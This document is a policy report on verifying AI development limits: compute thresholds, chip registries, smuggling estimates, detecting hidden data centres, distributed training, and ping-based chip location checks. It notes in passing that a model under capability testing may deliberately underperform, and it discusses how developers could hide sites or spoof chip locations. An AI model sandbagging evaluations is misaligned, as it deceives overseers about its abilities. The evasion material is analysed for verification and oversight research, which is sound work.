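A model built for one scientific task can be dangerous with far less compute than a general chatbot. The revoked US order therefore set a lower threshold for biology models, 10^23 operations. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded this threshold by a factor of six, and that many others came within a factor of ten. None of them seemed clearly more dangerous than earlier models. The order also missed models that had biological abilities but were trained mostly on other data, such as Galactica, a general science model.

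A lower threshold would catch more of these models, along with many harmless ones. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that training with 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At the same prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Specialised biology tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of their data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for these tools. Controls on dangerous biological data, or tests of specific abilities, would address the danger more directly.

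### Runs divided among stages and firms

Different companies may carry out different stages of a model's training. Many developers publish a base model, which others download and train further. Hooker argues that as this becomes more common, the total compute used over a model's life gets harder to calculate. Some training methods spread a single run across machines with many owners (the next section covers training across scattered sites).

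In theory, the solution is to attach the compute count to the model's weights, so that each developer adds to the previous developer's total. That requires the earlier developer to have kept and shared reliable records, and someone to be responsible for the combined total. The EU, however, holds a later developer responsible only if its own share is large.

Counting compute separately for each set of weights does not work when a system combines several models. Companies often build such systems, either by averaging the models' answers or by passing work from one model to the next. Each model may be well below the threshold while the whole system performs much better than any of them. Hooker notes that the rules she examined did not specify whether to add up the models' compute. Adding it all up would be simple, but a company that connected a dozen modest models to run a help desk might then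 exceed a threshold meant for frontier models.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses. They argue that compute should be used only to identify which models deserve a closer look, and that evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what safeguards a model needs. They would also let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even though the number of users doesn't measure harm.

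For this purpose, they think compute has practical advantages that other measures lack. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and cloud companies can help check it without seeing code or data. Cutting compute to avoid the rules usually means accepting a weaker model. And because large runs are expensive, the rules mainly burden companies that can afford to comply.

Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere when she wrote the essay, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. The scaling laws behind these thresholds predict loss much better than they predict specific abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models.

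Some of her other evidence is weaker. She shows that the best score on a public leaderboard for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years, and that small models now beat many larger ones. But training compute also depends on the amount of data, so her comparison does not show that the smaller models used less compute.

Both papers recommend that regulators look beyond compute, but they differ mainly on what should come first. Hooker proposes ranking models on an index of several measures, including test results, which are available only once there is a model to test. That is early enough to require developers to publish a safety report, but too late to require good security during training or to stop a run that would break an agreement. Compute is still the better first filter for rules that must take effect before training.

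Compute thresholds are a less reliable filter than they were. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended them in the GPT-4 era, arguing that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Reasoning models have weakened that link. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get a few leading companies talking to the government, but argues that they go out of date too easily to be used in rules that impose real costs.

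### Other ways to set the limit

There are several ways to keep a threshold useful for longer, but each makes the rule less predictable or harder to check.

| Design | Can a developer know in advance whether it is covered? | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold with periodic revision | Yes, until the next revision | Compute records for each model |
| Threshold relative to the frontier | Only by knowing what rivals are training | Compute records from every leading developer |
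| Developer's total compute | Yes | A full count of its chips and rented capacity |
| Developer's spending | Yes | Audited accounts, including affiliates |
| Capability trigger | No, only a forecast | Access to the model and skilled testers |

The smallest change is to revise the threshold periodically. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission amend its threshold, and Heim and Koessler say regulators should consider a change at least every couple of months. Deciding which way to move the threshold is hard, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it and evidence that models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, even though efficiency gains alone would justify lowering it.

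Lowering a cap also makes it harder to enforce. In the previous section's example, 10,000 H100s took about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency rises threefold a year and the cap falls to match, then after three years 370 H100s could reach the new cap in the same time. They would draw about half a megawatt before cooling, so they could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first task to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

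A relative threshold adjusts without a new decision. Heim and Koessler describe one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model. If that model used 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25. If someone then trained a model with 2×10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2×10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 would drop out of scope without becoming any safer. This may suit a regulator with limited staff who wants to study the newest models, but the threshold cannot hold back the frontier because it rises with the largest model.

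Hooker would instead have regulators examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models on her index. She expects this to give them a predictable number to examine, but that number would grow in proportion to the number of models developers release.

A limit on a developer's total compute would cover reinforcement learning, failed experiments and runs split into stages within the company, so a verifier would not have to decide which calculations belonged to which model. But the total would also include the compute that serves customers, so a popular product could push a company over the limit without any new training. Excluding that compute would require checking what the chips were doing. A company-wide limit also would not stop separate firms from sharing a training run.

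Spending is easier to audit, and California already uses a company's revenue to decide which developers have extra duties. But a fixed sum buys more compute each year. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 2.7× in three years. With the 27-fold gain from better algorithms in the earlier example, the same sum would buy about 73 times as much effective compute after three years. Leading developers' spending would also quickly exceed a fixed limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

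"Effective compute" is meant to correct for better algorithms by multiplying training compute by the estimated gain in efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation because there is no agreed way to measure the gain and the calculation could reveal a company's methods. With Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year for the gain, the correction over three years could be anywhere from 8× to 125,000×.

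Capability triggers are closest to what regulators care about. A dangerous model would be covered whether its ability came from distillation, narrow training or long reasoning at inference. But testers cannot easily prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a model may deliberately perform badly. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to test and capability to decide what happens next. Under that arrangement, a dangerous model below the compute threshold goes untested unless the regulator learns about it some other way.

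## Accounting for chips and finding undeclared data centres

A compute count based on a developer's own logs misses any chip the developer leaves out. To count the missing chips, a verifier can subtract the chips it can account for from the total that factories made. This doesn't show where the missing chips are, so the verifier also has to search for buildings where they could be running.

### Building the inventory

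The inventory starts with production records. A logic plant records how many working chips came off each wafer. A packaging plant records how many chips it joined to memory and how many failed testing, and a memory maker records how many stacks of memory it sold and to whom. A verifier can check these records against one another because each type of AI chip carries a fixed number of memory stacks. Nvidia's B200 has eight, so eight million stacks can make at most one million B200s. If the packaging plant reports only 900,000, the verifier has to account for the other 800,000 stacks, which may be in storage, in scrapped parts or in undeclared chips.

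Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new chip through all these steps until installation, and would by default refuse transfers to anyone outside the scheme. A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and address, and record every sale, move and disposal.

No registry yet covers the world's AI chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed a partial one in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Companies would notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, of each export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires some reporting of this kind. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil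 and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter then has to report the transaction.

With a registry in place, the verifier can calculate:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips in storage or transit − chips found in declared facilities

Each term in the accounting can be wrong. An owner could report a chip as scrapped and sell it, so someone has to witness the destruction or collect the remains. Many chips are also in storage or not yet running. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 at $21 billion, about 30 percent of a quarter's sales, and chips can take weeks or months after delivery to start running. If the factory and the data centre report on different dates, honestly shipped chips will appear to be missing.

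A 1 percent error in counting a stock of 20 million chips is 200,000 chips, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 each. Accounting can rule out an enormous hidden stock, but the error would have to be far smaller to rule out a single large cluster.

A registry can also be consistent but wrong if nobody checks that the serial numbers belong to the chips. In testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited a case in which smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. An inspector who only compared labels with a list would have found nothing missing. Attestation is harder to fake because it identifies each chip by a key inside it.

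A registry built on Nvidia's supply chain would not cover China's own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. A rough world total could ignore that amount, but a treaty with China would have to count it, which would require access to the Chinese plants' records.

### What outsiders can already trace

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a total of 20.2 million chips, which comes from Epoch AI's inventory, the best one publicly available. The total is probably in H100-equivalents, and since a newer chip counts as more than one H100, the number of physical chips would be lower. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding about 550,000 at the AI developer xAI and 850,000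 at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gives 15.7 million, exactly the number that Koopmanschap and Barten say has been traced to an owner. So the traced chips appear to belong to these seven companies.

Epoch AI traces chips mostly through financial data. It estimates sales from Nvidia's revenue and average prices, and divides them among the big buyers using Nvidia's disclosures and analysts' reports. It then checks whether the result fits what Microsoft and Meta spent on equipment. For CoreWeave, it uses data on electricity, and estimates that 781,000 H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. As a check, it applied the ratio of computing power to electrical capacity at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts, and got 734,000. The two estimates differ by about 6 percent, which is good for research from public sources but still amounts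 to 47,000 H100-equivalents.

Chips are much harder to trace to buildings than to owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, or about three million. The catalogue deliberately covers only sites big enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with access to private records could do far better. Knowing who owns the chips also reveals little about how they are used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a verifier would need the cloud companies' customer records to learn what either is training.

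Of the chips outside those seven companies, Chinese firms had legally bought or made 1.12 million H100-equivalents. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, firms such as Tesla, and unknown buyers. This group probably includes the smuggled chips, since Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips came from the big American owners.

These numbers describe the end of 2025 and are already far too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, a tenth of the entire stock at the end of 2025. If the untraced share has stayed the same, the number of untraced chips has grown with the total.

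Customs records are a second source of information on where chips go, but they are less useful to a verifier because they identify a country, not a building, and smugglers falsify them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips.

### Chips that reached China illegally

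US export controls have been an unplanned test of chip tracking. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Its median estimate for computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI compute in China.

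Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000, then adjusted for false allegations, failed shipments and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. The true total would be 1.25 times the detected amount at 80 percent, and ten times at 10 percent. Other estimates are similar, including a CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024, but the estimates are not independent of one another. Epoch AI's dealer model borrows heavily from the CNAS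 model, and a third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also builds on it.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes three likely routes:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, inside larger contracts with little-known suppliers.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
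- Companies with unclear ownership imported chips on a large scale. The main example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

The first two totals are tiny because C4ADS counted only chips named in public documents. In June 2026, officials at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth $13 million in a single case. The servers had been declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

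The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company whose co-founder was charged in the US in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) identifies the reported buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. Comparing the order with the available capacity would have raised suspicion before delivery.

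In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia cloud partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI's list of cases links about 10,000 chips to the company. A smaller American case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 chips.

Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to count chips physically. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips, and nobody has proved that it did. A treaty would need an inspector with no stake in the result, unlike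 Nvidia, which had an interest in finding the chips because it had sold them to Megaspeed.

Trade statistics can show where to look for smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent explanations. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country appears as trade between the two only in China's records. They consider prices stronger evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, too much for ordinary machines.

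The same analysts, who sell data on the chip industry, believe that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At Abilene's ratio, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, but the analysts' estimate covers most of an additional year and relies partly on private sources.

Renting chips abroad is a separate problem, because a registry could correctly list chips in Malaysia while a company in Beijing used them. Such renting was generally legal until the November rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. To enforce the rule, BIS needs records of the data centres' customers as well as the chips' locations. The next section covers the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are.

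### What is visible from outside

Chips that have dropped out of the records still need a building, electricity and cooling. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large cluster needs cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs change with the size of the site, using manufacturers' designs and US surveys of commercial buildings.

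| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings and heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers are common only on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so there is no reason to install them at a 1-megawatt site. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container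 and uses the type of air conditioning found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings, so even a sharper photograph would show nothing unusual.

The experimental evidence comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish the smallest detectable size, and the sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A better classifier or a human analyst might also find smaller sites. The practicality of a search also depends on the number of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buildings that were not data centres.

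Aircraft and drones can photograph buildings from the side and in finer detail, but they still capture only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records can also help reveal data centres. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and flat around the clock. A utility will notice a customer with this pattern at 10 megawatts. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are that size or larger, which is probably an undercount, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. An inspectorate could work through a list of that length. At 100 kilowatts, a flat load could be a telephone exchange or a shop with a lot of refrigeration, and the United States alone has millions of customers of that size.

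These limits are far above the cluster sizes that some proposed agreements would need to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s. That is about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find, so the agreement would have to rely on chip records and informants for almost the whole range between those two sizes.

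The gap also widens as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 41,000 in three years. Even if satellites still found everything above 10 megawatts, they could miss clusters four times as powerful as those they could miss today.

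### Deliberate concealment

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner who wanted to hide it could build it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling, or generate electricity privately so that no utility has a record. Private generation attracts less suspicion than it used to, because many legitimate data centres are now built with their own power plants. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A state with a nuclear navy could therefore power a very large cluster without connecting it to the grid.

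Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier facing active concealment cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They add that concealment has been little studied and that its potential is very uncertain. For example, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites at the scale needed for frontier training, and that nobody had seriously studied how to detect them.

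Other detection methods help mainly once a particular site is suspected. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibration from pumps and fans, even from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Intercepting communications reveals little about a single cluster, because the heavy traffic between its chips stays inside the building.

The workforce of a large secret data centre is harder to hide than its cooling towers, because it includes builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom may talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposes questioning the companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment, since their order records could reveal a site with no visible cooling towers, and sending inspectors to sites that look suspicious in satellite images.

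CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. CNAS calculates that the SEC programme has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. Rewards should work well against smugglers and private companies. They are less promising in a state that imprisons people for leaking secrets, unless informants can leave the country. Rewards also become less useful as sites shrink, because a container of chips needs hardly any staff.

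### Training across scattered sites

A developer could also avoid large buildings by spreading one training run over many small ones. For a long time this was impractical because the sites would have had to exchange too much data. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different data and then average the resulting corrections to the weights at every step, often every few seconds. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes per parameter is 20 gigabytes. Sending it every ten seconds takes 16 gigabits per second, which is easy inside a data centre but expensive between cities.

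Low-communication methods let each group train alone for many steps before it shares its results. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, the groups exchange results about once every 500 steps. For the same model, average traffic falls to 32 megabits per second, which a good home connection can carry. The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. The original experiments showed no loss of quality with eight groups, but the models were small. Google researchers later tested models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that quality fell as the number of groups rose, though the loss was smaller for larger models.

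The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the formula in the section on counting compute, the training took 6×10^22 FLOP. It used up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing, compared with 96 percent when all the groups were in the United States.

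By early 2026, another project had trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 5×10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large companies also split training between their own data centres, but each of those is big enough to detect.

Memory limits how small the sites can be. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs 8 terabytes, the combined memory of 100 H100s. With these methods, each site normally holds a full copy of the model, so the smallest useful site for a model this size would draw about 100 kilowatts. Gaming cards have less memory, so a site would need several hundred of them on a fast local network. Researchers have also tried splitting the model between sites, but this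 requires much more frequent communication.

Even with that limit, spreading chips across many small sites defeats most physical detection. Satellites would find a single site with 10,000 H100s, but a hundred sites with 100 each have the same total computing power and look like ordinary buildings. The revoked US reporting rule would not have covered them either, because it applied to machines in a single data centre.

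A project scattered across many sites has more chances of being discovered. If each of 100 sites had an independent 2 percent chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, and finding one site may not lead inspectors to the others. Unlike a single cluster, the sites also have to exchange data over outside networks, but a few gigabytes at a time are easy to hide in ordinary traffic.

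Chip accounting is the better defence here because it does not depend on the size of the building. Ten thousand missing H100s would be unaccounted for whether they were in one hall or spread across a hundred containers. But this works only for chips that the registry covers, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten analyse are mostly about AI chips. Gaming cards are sold in ordinary shops to millions of buyers, and nobody has a practical plan for tracking them.

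## Checking where a chip is

A registry can list an address for every chip and still be wrong about where some of them are. An inspector can check in person, or a server can time how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which limits how far away the chip can be. The timing method, called ping-based location verification, lets a modest number of servers check many thousands of chips remotely. It is one of the options in the Chip Security Act, a US bill that was added to the text of the annual defence bill in December 2026.

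### How timing limits distance

The servers that do the checking are called landmarks, because the verifier knows exactly where they are. A check has six steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, as in attestation, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
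4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the verifier works out where all their distances overlap.
6. The verifier compares that area with the chip's registered address and reports any mismatch.

The maximum distance is

d = v × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds (ms), the signal spent at most 5 ms going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. In a vacuum light covers 300,000 km per second, which would put the chip within 1,500 km. A cautious verifier uses the larger figure, because it holds for any route the signal might have taken.

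The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. The owner can also make the chip look farther away by adding delay on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply could come from a nearby chip or a distant one.

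Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 ms. The chip must be within 750 km, because the signal cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a round trip would take at least 13 ms. The chip could therefore be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in Hainan or mainland China. This may be enough for export controls. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let owners prove only that a chip is not in China.

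Most AI chips cannot run this exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline, warns that this processor must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or sign on its behalf. The outline also proposes that each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, because network traffic delayed that one least.

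The method needs no new hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a prototype that a small team of software engineers built for the H100 in a few weeks, using software anyone can get. In principle, owners of chips that have already left the United States could install something similar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates the method highly feasible, but allows two to four years for it.

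### Landmarks, false alarms and silent chips

The speed of light gives a safe limit on distance, but often a very loose one. Landmarks can help tighten it by sending signals to one another over known distances and recording how long real networks take. If a 10 ms round trip in some region nearly always means less than 400 km, the verifier can use 400 km as the limit instead of 1,000. The technical outline suggests a limit that covers about 95 percent of these observations.

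The tighter limit is statistical, so it can be wrong in ways that the physical limit cannot. Some chips that are where their owners say they are will fall outside it. A chip on an unusually direct line may also seem closer than it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, gives the example of private fibre that carries no other traffic. The speed of light limits how much closer such a line can make a chip seem, so the error matters most when the permitted and forbidden places are close together.

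Accuracy also depends on having landmarks nearby. In one European study, 80 landmarks were enough to place computers within about 100 km, and a US study got similar accuracy with 450. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers 31,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium. This accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Germany or China, but not whether it is in Singapore or the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. The outline recommends extra landmarks near the borders of restricted countries, and perhaps authenticated satellite signals for data centres close to those borders.

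IAPS suggests regulators could also look for large groups of chips in one region, which might be an undeclared training cluster. But with a precision of 100 km, they couldn't distinguish ten thousand chips in one hall from ten thousand spread over several cities.

Network routing also causes false alarms. In countries with less developed infrastructure, a message between two buildings in the same city may travel through a neighbouring country. If the detour adds 10 ms, the calculated maximum distance grows by 1,000 km. Repeating the check over hours or days removes random errors, but a permanent detour gives the same misleading result every time.

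The number of people available to investigate alarms limits the system's size, because even a low error rate would create a lot of work. If one check in a thousand wrongly flagged a chip, daily checks on a million chips would produce a thousand false alarms a day. By comparison, the signals are a small load for modern servers. Checking a million chips once a week, with 20 measurements from each of five landmarks, takes about 165 exchanges per second worldwide.

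Location is hardest to check when a chip does not respond. Most data centres block unexpected outside signals, so owners have to configure their networks to let the landmarks' signals through. Some sensitive sites have no outside connection at all, and chips in storage, in transit or under repair are switched off. A smuggler can therefore leave a chip disconnected instead of faking its location.

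If 2 percent of a million honestly held chips were offline at any time, a stolen batch of 1,000 that went offline would be hidden among 20,000 others. The batch would stand out more if all 1,000 had gone to the same buyer and stopped responding within weeks of delivery. The rules for chips that stop responding therefore matter as much as the timing. Owners would have to report sales, repairs and disposals, and explain long gaps. Without such rules, the system would mostly confirm the locations of honestly held chips.

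### Other ways to locate a chip

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judges each method on four criteria: roughly, whether an outsider can check the result (verifiable), whether the result is precise enough (accurate), whether the method holds up against an owner who cheats (secure), and whether it is practical to use repeatedly (repeatable).

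Only ping-based verification and physical inspection meet all four criteria. According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, none of the other methods is secure enough, and some are also hard to verify or not accurate enough. The precision figures in the table come from IAPS.

| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Main difficulty | Meets all four CSET criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time a signed reply | 10 to 1,000 km | Chip must be online and near a landmark | Yes |
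| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Exact | Slow and expensive to repeat | Yes |
| GPS | Equipment at the site reports its position from satellite signals | 3 to 100 m | Signals are easy to fake and weak indoors | No |
| Network topology | The chip's network connections or nearby transmitters suggest where it is | 50 to 500 m in cities | Relies on insecure public networks | No |
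| Inventory software | A program reports which chips the owner has | Depends on the owner's records | The owner controls the machine that reports | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Depends on what the camera shows | The inspector cannot choose what to examine | No |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips in for examination | None for the usual site | Shows who can produce the chip, not where it runs | No |

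GPS is hundreds or thousands of times more precise than timing a ping, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. Accuracy to three metres is no use if the chip's owner can fake the location. Video has a similar weakness, since the copied serial numbers in the smuggling case Allen described would have looked right on camera.

Owners who know the date of a physical inspection can move chips in or out beforehand. Short-notice visits reduce this problem, but they require inspectors near every site and a host government that lets them in. CSET therefore recommends combining the two methods it approves, using pings to find suspicious cases and inspectors to investigate them.

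CSET would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That could be the chip's designer, an independent body or BIS, the US export control agency. An independent body would run the servers, which would avoid the conflict of interest Nvidia had when it audited Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company.

### What checking would cost

CSET compared the two approved methods, pings and inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The advantage of pings also grows over time, because adding a thousand chips to a ping system takes little extra work, while inspectors must visit each new site.

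The consistency of the result suggests that it does not depend on a particular assumption about how much smuggling there is. But it compares only what the methods detect, and enforcement also requires follow-up. When a chip stops responding, someone still has to find out whether it has reached China or been sent for repair.

CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But CSET was assessing a different system, which includes inspections to follow up leads and a central organisation that keeps track of every chip's owner.

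$1 million spread over 100,000 chips is $10 per chip. A system a hundred times as expensive would cost $1,000 per chip. Each chip costs around $50,000 at the server prices given earlier, so cost alone is unlikely to rule the idea out.

CSET mainly doubts how much the system would achieve. The system would produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding it, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling those extra costs would deter. His report adds that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. The case for the technology is therefore fairly modest, but even an incomplete list of missing chips would help an agency that now learns of diversion from tips, trade data and occasional visits.

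### When the key no longer identifies the chip

A timed reply shows that something near the landmark holds the chip's secret key, which normally only the chip has. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a decoy at the approved site and move the real chip elsewhere. The decoy's replies would have valid signatures and the right timing, so more landmarks would not help. Each chip has its own key, so doing this for many chips is laborious, but a state with a good laboratory might consider it worthwhile. The section on chips that limit their own use covers how hard keys are to extract.

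*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its physical peculiarities, since no two chips are manufactured exactly alike. A GPU contains many small processors, and Tee and Happel have them all try to add one to a shared counter at the same time, over and over. The order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip, and this order is the fingerprint.

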